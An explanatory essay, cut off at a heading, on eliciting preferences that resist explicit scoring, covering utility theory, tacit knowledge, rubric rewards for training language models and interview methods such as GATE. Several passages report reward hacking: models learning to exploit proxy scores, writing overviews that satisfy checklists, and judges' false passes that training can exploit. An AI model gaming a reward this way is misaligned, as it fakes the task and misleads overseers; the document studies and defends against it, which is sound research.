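# Eliciting preferences that resist explicit scoring, using language models

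## What a scoring function is, and how a preference can resist one

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions, offering comparisons or watching what they choose. Anyone who chooses for someone else, or builds a machine to do so, depends on it. The usual aim is a rule that gives each option a number, because a computer can then search for the option with the highest number. Some preferences are easy to state as a rule, such as a traveller's preference for the cheapest direct flight. But people can also recognise a good story, a fair exception or a research question worth a year's work without being able to write a formula that would identify one.

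A literary magazine editor has a pile of short stories and room for one. She reads them all and chooses a story about a lighthouse keeper. When a colleague asks why, she praises its voice and ending, then admits that other stories had a good voice and a good ending too. She is sure of her choice but can't fully explain it.

### The terms, applied to the editor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". An editor who puts the lighthouse story above a story about a ferry has expressed a preference, while calling the lighthouse story good only evaluates one story. A scoring function, which economists call a utility function, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. It is a hand-designed objective if a person chose its terms and weights and wrote them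 down.

Suppose the editor's assistant writes a scoring function. He marks every story out of ten for its opening, voice and ending, and weights these marks at 50%, 30% and 20%. Lighthouse gets 6, 9 and 9, for a weighted score of 7.5. Ferry gets 9, 7 and 6, for a score of 7.8. Ferry scores higher, but the editor picks Lighthouse.

The assistant's total is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what the editor wants, and the mismatch between the two is called misspecification. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the relation as G = M + ξ, where G is the intended goal, M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy. Here, ξ is whatever the editor's judgement contains that the marks miss. One wrong pick does not show whether the weights are wrong, the marks are wrong, or the formula lacks a term.

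Next month a writer who has seen the formula sends in a story with a dazzling first page and not much after it. It gets 10, 7 and 5, a total of 8.1, and goes to the top of the list, though the editor likes it less than either of the others. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score while moving away from what it was meant to measure. A language model trained to write high-scoring stories could learn to write the same kind of story without seeing the formula. The general warning is Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes its common form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

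The assistant could have elicited her preference instead of using the formula. He could have asked her what she disliked about Ferry, gone through ten years of back issues, or shown her a scenario, which is a concrete case, real or invented, for her to judge.

### When numbers can stand for a preference

A scoring function for the editor's preference may exist even if nobody can write it. The function represents her preference if story X scores at least as high as story Y exactly when she finds X at least as good as Y. For a finite pile of stories, such a function exists if and only if her preference is complete and transitive, a theorem that appears in both MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* and Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Her preference is complete if, for any two stories, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever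 she finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, she also finds X at least as good as Z.

The one-line proof in the MIT notes assigns each story the number of stories in the pile that it is at least as good as, counting itself. In a pile of three, if the editor ranks Lighthouse above Ferry and Ferry above Orchard, the stories get 3, 2 and 1, which reproduces her ranking. Transitivity guarantees that a better story never gets a lower count, since it is at least as good as everything that the worse one is at least as good as. By completeness, if Ferry is not at least as good as Lighthouse, then Lighthouse must be strictly better, and its count is at least one higher because it includes Lighthouse itself and Ferry's does not.

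Each of the following two cases breaks one of the conditions. In the first, she prefers Lighthouse to Ferry, Ferry to Orchard, and Orchard to Lighthouse. In the second, she prefers both Lighthouse and Ferry to Orchard but has no verdict between the two, not even that they are equally good.

| Story | Clear ranking | Cycle | No verdict on Lighthouse and Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 3 | 2 | 2 |
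| Ferry | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orchard | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the cycle, every story gets the same count, as if she did not care which one she printed, even though she has a strict preference in every pair. No other numbers would work, because Lighthouse would need a higher number than Ferry, Ferry a higher one than Orchard, and Orchard a higher one than Lighthouse. In the last column, Lighthouse and Ferry have the same count, but she has not judged them equal.

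The theorem's numbers show only an order. The numbers 900, 2 and 1 would represent the clear ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so the size of a gap means nothing. More importantly, the score is a lookup table. Somebody has to know the whole ranking before the counting can start, and the table has no score for a story that arrives tomorrow. The theorem extends to countably infinite sets, and so to every text that anyone could ever type, but an assistant with a deadline can't use an infinite table. He wants a short formula that works from features of the story, and completeness and transitivity are not enough to guarantee one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adding up weighted scores for separate aspects requires strong assumptions of independence between them. Roughly, a better ending has to be worth the same amount whatever the voice is like, which few editors would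 accept.

### Four ways of resisting a score

A preference can resist scoring because no program can check the quality it depends on. Software can check whether a story is within the magazine's word limit, but it has no test for whether the voice holds steady. The editor can still name that quality, and a reader who understands her can look for it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, base their study of taste in seven fields, from fiction to mathematics, on this distinction. In their example of an academic paper, a program can check whether the experiments are reproducible. Judging whether the paper compares itself with appropriate baselines takes a reader, who can be told what to look for. They put elegant presentation in a third class, for qualities that can't be put into words.

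The editor's trouble with Lighthouse falls into that third class, because she cannot put what she knows into words. Spangher and colleagues report that in every field, a model trained on people's choices predicts those choices better than written criteria do, though they decline to claim that the difference is tacit knowledge in the philosophical sense.

The philosophers' sense goes back to Michael Polanyi, who starts *The tacit dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a face among a million without being able to say how. In the earlier *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argues that when we attend to a whole, we rely on many particulars that we are aware of only through what they contribute to it. The British police of the time kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness,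 but even that composite was only one clue among others. On this account, the editor attends to the story while relying on its rhythm, its omissions and much else, and if she inspects these one by one, she loses sight of the whole that gave them meaning. Polanyi accepted that study can reveal some of the particulars, as motion studies do for physical skills, but he thought such studies always incomplete. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* observes that his slogan is ambiguous, since "cannot tell" might mean not at the moment or not ever.

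The sociologist Harry Collins addresses that ambiguity in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because people keep secrets or don't realise that others need telling. For example, the editor ran two sea stories last spring and assumes that everyone remembers. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Chicago Reference gives the rules of language as the example. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". He thinks a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.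 An editor's sense of what now reads as stale looks like collective knowledge. Collins also holds that cycling is less tacit than Polanyi supposed, because a robot might ride by a formula. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he has confused the task with the rider's knowledge of it. The objection seems right, and it also applies to taste, because a program that predicted all of the editor's choices would not thereby enable her to put them into words.

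A third source of resistance is the unforeseen case. The magazine takes only unpublished work, and then it receives a superb story that its author once posted on a blog with eleven readers. The editor may know at once that the story deserves an exception, but the rules she wrote last year wouldn't have included one because the question had never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some can be resolved in exactly one way, because the person already has a complete preference that reflection can uncover. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing to settle which. If the blog story exposes a gap of the second kind, the editor's ruling creates a preference she did not have before, though the two kinds look much alike to an observer.

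Finally, the preference may not be a complete, stable ordering. Two stories may be good in ways that she cannot compare. Her comparisons may also run in a circle, even if she is thinking clearly. The encyclopedia retells George Schumm's example of a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer finds the red ball in the first box more attractive than the red ball in the second, and the other balls in those two boxes equally attractive, so the first box beats the second. In the same way, the second box beats the third on its green ball, and the third beats the first on its blue one. An editor comparing stories on voice, plot and ending can form the same kind of cycle. Many economists would call the cycle a lapse of rationality and not a preference that anyone should respect.

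Stability can fail even if each comparison looks sensible. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the condition for an editor's choices from every possible pile to fit one ranking. If she ever chooses Lighthouse when Ferry is in the pile, then whenever she chooses Ferry when Lighthouse is in the pile, Lighthouse must be equally acceptable. She breaks this condition if she switches to Ferry because a second, weaker lighthouse story has come in and made the subject feel tired. Her switch violates the notes' assumption that a chooser does not learn from the options on offer.

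When a preference depends on qualities that no program can check, knowledge that people can't put into words, or cases nobody foresaw, a score that captures it could still exist, even if nobody has written it yet. But if the preference is not an ordering, no score can represent it. How much this matters depends on the task. For example, an editor who needs one story and knows that "Lighthouse" is the best doesn't need to rank the forty she is rejecting.

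### What a language model can do about it

Language models, programs that read and write ordinary prose, can help in three roles. In the first, the model interviews the editor. It starts from a short brief, such as "find out what this editor looks for", and bases each new question on her last answer. If she says that she dislikes endings that explain themselves, it might ask whether she would have taken Ferry without the last paragraph. The model can then reduce the transcript to a list of criteria, or keep it whole and consult it when predicting her view of a new story. An interview is good at bringing out preferences she never thought to mention, but it can't bring out those she is unable to put into words.

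When a model invents scenarios, she only has to judge them, not explain her preferences. The model might write two versions of Lighthouse that differ only in the final scene, or make up the blog story before any real author submits one. An invented case can test the exact point where her earlier answers leave the model's predictions most uncertain, while such a case might not appear among real submissions for years.

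A model can stand in for the editor as a judge. A developer can give this judge model a rubric, which is a list of written, weighted criteria, and have it mark each story against every item. The score can then include criteria such as "the voice holds steady", which no ordinary program could check. In rubric-free judging, the developer provides no list and asks the model only which of two stories is better overall. A preference model instead learns from a record of people's choices, here the stories the editor accepted and rejected, and predicts which she would choose next.

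What to do with these tools depends on why one thinks the editor fell silent. One option is to write the criteria down, expecting that with enough work most of her reasons can be put into words that other people can inspect and correct. Another is to ask her questions, since she can answer them and judge scenarios long before she can state a rule. A third is to let a model judge without stated criteria, hoping that it will pick the better story much as she does and that a list would only make its choices worse. The fourth is to accept that some preferences have no single score, and to stop building systems as though they did.

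## The case for writing the criteria down

The magazine assistant's formula made two mistakes in two months, but both were easy to trace. It ranked Ferry above Lighthouse, then ranked a story with a dazzling first page above both, and the weights showed that half of every score came from the opening. People who favour written criteria think this visibility is worth accepting a good deal of error. The editor can read the formula, a rejected author can dispute it, and the assistant can change it and rescore the whole pile by the same rule.

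The formula is a weighted sum, the simplest kind of hand-designed objective. The assistant can use the editor's choices to repair it without asking her to name better weights, because each choice rules some weights out. She prefers Ferry to the newcomer. The two have the same mark for voice, but Ferry is one point behind on its opening and one point ahead on its ending, so the ending must count for more than the opening. If he swaps those two weights, making the opening 20% and the ending 50%, Lighthouse gets 8.4, Ferry 6.9 and the newcomer 6.6, which matches her order.

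*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this way of finding weights on 80 evaluators, using one to eight of each person's early choices. If no weights fit all the choices, no weighted sum of those criteria can represent them, and the assistant knows he needs different criteria or a different kind of formula. Weights that fit can still mispredict later choices, so the paper recommends checking the weights separately.

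### Why crude weights can beat a judge

The classic evidence for weighted sums comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if a statistical procedure chose its weights to give the best predictions, and "improper" if they were chosen more crudely, such as by intuition, at random, or by making them all equal. He compared both kinds with human judges in five studies. The judges included clinical psychologists, graduate students and a university admissions committee. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

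| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
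| Experimenters' values for ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study, and beat the fitted weights in three of the four where Dawes gives a figure. Dawes chose the size of the random weights at random but fixed their direction in advance, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. The results are consistent across the studies, although some of the numbers are shaky (the admissions committee's .19 is based on 23 students).

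Dawes's explanation is that people are good at noticing what matters and bad at combining what they notice. In one study he cites, doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was overall. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they coded did. A formula also gives the same answer for the same case every time.

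The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If marks for openings and endings are uncorrelated and equally spread out, a formula that counts the opening double and one that counts the ending double will still correlate at .80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes reports that they need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal weights. Two formulas that correlate at .80 can still pick different winners, as the assistant found with Lighthouse and Ferry.

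It is less clear how far this applies to taste. Grades and survival times are facts independent of both the judge and the formula, so a formula can predict them more accurately than the judge. The standard for the editor's magazine is her own preference, and a formula can at most apply it more consistently than she does on a bad day. Dawes's comparison also holds only when the judge and the formula use the same coded information, but the editor has read the story. The formula works best when a higher mark on any feature is an improvement regardless of the other marks. His evidence supports having people choose and mark the features and a formula add up the marks.

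That division can also settle a dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. They said it should stop an attacker, cause little serious injury and spare bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three criteria. Nobody could agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

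Dawes also thinks that explicit rules are fairer. If a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. The editor's exception for the story posted on a blog is unfair in the same way, because other writers with blogs may have read her rules and never sent their stories in. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system to a university committee that had to cut fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted one, after finding that it could not defend cuts made by intuition. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and argue that experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

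### From a rubric to a reward

Dawes's judges had test scores and grades to add up. A story or a page of medical advice has no such numbers, and until recently a person had to read it and assign them. A judge model can now do this thousands of times an hour, which makes written criteria usable in reinforcement learning. In this method, a language model writes many answers, a scoring function gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A rubric extends it to other subjects by splitting "is this good?" into smaller questions.

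*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. One criterion, with a weight of 5, requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Another, with a weight of 4, requires it to explain why a doctor would start with only a partial correction. A doctor who thinks the dose is wrong can find that criterion and change it, which they couldn't do with a preference model trained on thousands of choices.

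Turning the rubric into a reward takes three steps. First, a person or a model writes the criteria and gives each a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault. Next, the judge model reads the answer and decides, for each criterion, whether the description fits. Finally, a program combines these verdicts into a number between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

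R = [ Σ (merits) wₖgₖ + Σ (faults) |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ (all) |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the description as fitting and 0 otherwise. An answer earns the weight of each merit it has and each fault it avoids.

Suppose the editor's rubric gives +3 for a steady voice, +2 for an ending that follows from the story, and −1 for a narrator who explains the moral. The judge finds that Ferry has a steady voice, an ending that does not follow from the story, and a narrator who does not explain the moral. The reward is (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or 0.67. If the narrator did explain the moral, the reward would be 3/6, or 0.5.

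Other versions of the formula give different scores. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the weights of any faults and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which gives Ferry 3/5, or 0.6. The difference is clearest for a very bad answer, such as a blank page, which has no merits but also no moralising narrator. It scores 1/6 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

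The judge's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judge models with the majority vote of three stronger ones. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were marking criteria as met when they weren't, which a model in training can learn to exploit.

### What training on rubrics has gained

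Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had language models write a rubric for each, guided by a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same judge, but had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. HealthBench marks answers against rubrics written by physicians, so part of the larger gain may come from the model having been trained on rubrics. This concern doesn't apply to GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple-choice.

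The best method had the judge read all the criteria and then give one overall rating, instead of using a weighted sum. This departs from Dawes's division of labour and makes the scoring less transparent, because readers can see the criteria but not how the judge combined them. The weights themselves mattered little, as Dawes would have expected. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the trained model scored 37.2% when the rubrics labelled some criteria as more important than others and 38.8% when they did not. The choice of criteria mattered more. A fixed list of general virtues did worse than rubrics written for each question. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for those written with one and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

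Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, worked with 130,000 everyday requests to chatbots. For each request, they collected answers of varying quality and asked a large model to list the ways an answer could fail. These became a checklist, with each item weighted from 0 to 100. The same large model then scored pairs of answers on each item, also from 0 to 100, and training pushed a smaller model towards the answer with the higher weighted average. The table compares this method with the same large model judging without a checklist, and with Skywork, a leading reward model (a preference model used to supply rewards). All figures are percentages.

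| Benchmark | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The same judge did better with a checklist than without one in every row, which is good evidence that the list itself helped. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. The checklist beats Skywork on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model obeys explicit instructions, but loses on the last two, which compare answers on overall quality, and the loss on AlpacaEval is large. Skywork is also much better at picking the safer of two answers, with 93.0% correct against 71.4%. So the checklist's advantage is clearest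 where the user has already said what they want, whereas the editor's trouble is with preferences that haven't been stated.

Rubrics can help even where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics when it reaches the right result. It also reports that training on a mix of checkable problems and rubric-marked questions worked better than training on either alone.

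### The difficulty of writing a reward by hand

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that people can write good criteria. The best evidence for that doubt comes from robotics and driving, where engineers have written reward functions for decades. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for training self-driving cars and found flaws in almost every one. One check compares the function's ranking of a few drives with a person's ranking. Another calculates how often a car could crash and still score higher than a car that never leaves its parking space.

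In 2023, Serena Booth and colleagues studied how experts design reward functions. Experts usually write one, train a system on it, look at the result and adjust. Through computer experiments and observations of experts at work, the researchers found that this process produces rewards tuned to one learning algorithm, which may work badly with another. Experts also tend to judge each step on its own, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over all steps. For example, a robot that receives a small reward for every moment it spends near a door can collect more by staying there than by going through.

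One answer is to have a language model do the trial and error. In Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues built in 2023, GPT-4 read the code of a simulated robot's environment and wrote several reward functions as programs. The system trained a robot on each, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for improved versions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But the system chose which program to keep by using a separate measure of success for each task, such as how far the robot ran, and a magazine has no such measure apart from its editor's judgment.

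For text, models write smaller programs. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write code for a checklist item only when it was confident that code could check it, as with a request to use the letter R at least three times. Programs are useful for counting letters, which judge models do badly, but they are bad at almost everything else. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the program gave full marks to both a correct translation and a string of garbage in several scripts, while the judge gave the garbage zero. On FollowBench, training with programs alone led to a score of 73.6%, the judge alone to 73.8%, and the two together to 75.3%. However, leaving out the programs gave better results when training started from a version of the model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

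### Repairing a rubric in use

Defenders of written criteria reply to critics that a visible mistake can be repaired, even if nobody gets the criteria right the first time. Rubric training has already produced examples. In early experiments, the models that Viswanathan and colleagues trained sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, because the overview satisfied the checklist. The researchers noticed and added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without padding, and in a suitable tone.

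Rezaei and colleagues automate this kind of repair. They give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions it and adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Another mentions it and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues consider the second addition useful and the first a distraction. (A chemist might object that sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too. If "says that the reaction is specific" became a criterion, the chemist could point to it and have it removed.)

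Their method extends the rubric during training. At each step, the current model and an earlier version of it answer the same question. A second language model compares the two answers, looks for differences that the rubric does not yet cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. After eight comparisons, it merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight additions. Training then continues with the longer rubric. Comparing pairs worked better than asking for new criteria based on a single answer.

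On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference system, the original model won 30.0% of the time. Training on fixed rubrics written by people raised this to 46.4%, and revising the rubrics during training raised it to 55.0%. Much of that improvement probably comes from longer answers, which judge models tend to favour. On the version of the test that corrects for length, the original model won 28.2% of the time, and training with fixed rubrics brought no gain (28.0%), while revising them brought a gain of about two points (30.4%). The case for revision is a little stronger on Arena-Hard, where the win rate was 52.4% with fixed rubrics and 56.5% with revised ones.

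Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to keep adding criteria. They show that the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, which someone who thinks taste resists scoring would deny.

A rubric can also be tested before any training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model attack a rubric and another repair it. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but is bad in some other way. Asked for the capital of France, it might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate judge agrees that the defect is serious, the second model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.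 The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written straight from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the strongest rival method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. When the first model wrote new answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was only 72.8%, so the deliberate search for loopholes accounts for much of the gain. All the criteria had equal weights. Yang and colleagues also report that training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

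Each of these repairs needs a person or model to recognise a bad answer that the current rubric scores highly. Viswanathan and colleagues had to notice that an overview did not answer the question, and the attack on the Paris rubric succeeds only when a judge sees a fault that no criterion covers. At the magazine, the editor does this, and knew the story with the dazzling first page was weak before anyone had written a rule against it.

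## The case for asking people questions and showing them scenarios

People who favour asking point out that the editor can judge a story before she has a rule for it. To write a rule, she has to think of every consideration in advance, decide how much each one matters and guess which odd cases will turn up. Answering a question is easier because she only has to respond to a consideration that someone else has picked out, and judging a story is easier still because she does it for a living.

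*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who writes a paragraph about his taste in articles. He likes science, especially AI and outer space, and doesn't enjoy finance. When a language model asks about his hobbies, he replies that he plays tennis and reads a lot about it. He had left this out of his paragraph because it hadn't occurred to him, not because he wanted to hide it or found it hard to say.

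Their experiments found similar gaps in real people's accounts of their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu when shown it. Participants who described their taste in articles gave their descriptions an average of 5.3 out of 7 for how well they covered that taste. After they saw the articles they had to judge, the average fell to 3.9. People leave out more than they realise, so any list of criteria the editor gives when asked is likely to be incomplete.

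### How GATE conducts an interview

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and first released it in 2023. It treats an interview as a trade-off between a person's effort and the accuracy of the predictions that come out of it. The best way of asking is the one that makes this sum smallest, on average across people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here f stands for the person's own judgements, s for everything they told the system, and f̂(s) for a model's predictions from s. C measures effort, for example by counting the words the person typed. A measures how far the predictions are from the person's judgements, and α and β are the weights on C and A.

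Suppose a model mispredicts the editor's verdict on 20 of 100 stories after asking her ten questions, and on 15 after asking thirty. If a wrong prediction bothers her as much as answering two questions, the total burden is 10 + 40 = 50 for ten questions and 30 + 30 = 60 for thirty, so the model should stop at ten. If a wrong prediction bothers her as much as answering five questions, the totals are 110 and 105, and the longer interview is better.

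Li and colleagues sort methods of getting information from people along two axes. A method is passive if the person supplies everything at once, and interactive if each request depends on earlier answers. It is example-based if the person labels cases, and free-form if they can use their own words.

| | Example-based | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of cases | Prompting: the person writes a description |
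| Interactive | Active learning: the person labels cases that the system picks from a pool | GATE: the person answers questions that a language model writes |

GATE is meant to let people express their preferences freely, as in a written description, while the model follows up, as in active learning. The model receives a short description of the task, the transcript so far, and an instruction to ask whatever would reveal the most about topics it has not yet covered.

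Li and colleagues had a language model ask people three kinds of question. The first kind presents an invented case, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine", and asks whether the person would want to read it. The second is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness. The third is an open question, such as what the person does in their free time and why. Open questions cover more of a person's preferences than invented cases do, but they are less concrete and can be hard to answer. Early on, the researchers also tried an unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself, or followed the latest reply and lost track of the task.

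### What five minutes of questions achieved

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people, each of whom spent up to five minutes with one method on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions. Each person then judged a fixed set of new cases (16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 addresses). GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case.

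The score for a case is the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. The researchers tracked how much this score improved minute by minute and took the area under the curve, so a method that reaches a given level in the first minute beats one that reaches it in the fifth.

The study compared the interviews with descriptions that other participants spent up to five minutes writing. For articles, it added two groups who labelled real headlines from a collection of 160,000. The system picked headlines at random for one group and chose a varied set for the other. There was no such collection for the tasks on bread theft and email addresses.

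In all three subjects, GPT-4 predicted people better after an interview than with no information about them, although for email addresses only the invented cases made a statistically significant difference. Open questions did significantly better than the rival methods for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written descriptions for stealing bread. In the preprint of the same title, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) report that interviews beat written descriptions in 7 of 10 settings on the area score, and in 6 of 10 on a measure that ignores speed. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

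Much of the interviews' advantage is speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final predictions after five minutes, the interviews were still generally ahead, but the differences were less often statistically significant. Predictions based on the interviews seem to improve quickly and then level off. Each combination of method and topic had only 19 to 31 participants, all English speakers from the United States. The researchers call their moral test very simplistic. They also checked whether the interviews had shifted people's judgements and saw no sign of it.

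The article test shows that questions recover what people overlooked, such as an interest in tennis, but it gives much less evidence about whether questions recover what people can't put into words, such as the editor's feeling for a steady voice.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether models newer than GPT-4 do better. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, released a year later, make predictions from the same transcripts. Open questions still beat every other method for articles but lagged behind for email addresses, partly because GPT-4o gave too much weight to careless answers. One participant said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign. GPT-4o concluded that this person would reject "user@domain.edu", which doesn't follow. The person accepted it, as GPT-4 had predicted. In a smaller test on articles with yes-or-no questions, Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4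 at both asking and predicting.

### Measuring what a question is worth

GATE prompts a model to ask the most informative question and relies on the model to choose it. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley published a way to calculate how informative a question is. His measure, expected information gain, uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

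EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ( H[p(y | θ, x)] )

Here x is a question, y is the answer and θ is the preference that the interviewer wants to learn. The first term is the current uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the interviewer already knew the preference. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the preference, which is the only part the answer can remove.

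Li and colleagues mention a reader who says she likes articles about tennis. She might follow the professional circuit, or she might want to improve her serve. Suppose both are equally likely, and the interviewer considers asking whether she would read a report on yesterday's semi-final. A follower of the circuit would say yes with probability 0.9, and someone working on her serve with probability 0.2.

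The overall chance of a yes is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, so the answer has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The entropy would be 0.47 bits if she were known to follow the circuit and 0.72 bits if she were known to be working on her serve, for an average of 0.60. The question therefore provides about 0.40 bits of information on average, out of the 1 bit needed to tell the two possibilities apart. A yes would raise the probability that she follows the circuit from 0.5 to 0.82, and a no would lower it to 0.11.

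Asking whether she likes reading about tennis would be useless, because both kinds of reader would say yes. A question can also be useless when nobody can guess the answer. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) imagine an interviewer who wants to learn someone's taste in films and asks about their favourite ice cream. The answers would vary a great deal, but just as much among people with the same taste in films. An interviewer who chose a question only because its answer was the least predictable might well ask about ice cream.

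Choudhury and colleagues make the same point with a game of Twenty Questions in which the questioner already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The numbers are illustrative and are in the paper's own units.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the target were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
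| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The assistant wants to predict which stories the editor will accept, and a question could reveal a lot about her without helping him do that. For example, her opinion of verse drama doesn't help him if nobody submits any. *VISTA* (2026) addresses this by choosing the survey question that should reveal the most about the person's answers to a set of target questions. It can also end the interview early for people whose answers have already revealed enough.

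### Interviewers that calculate

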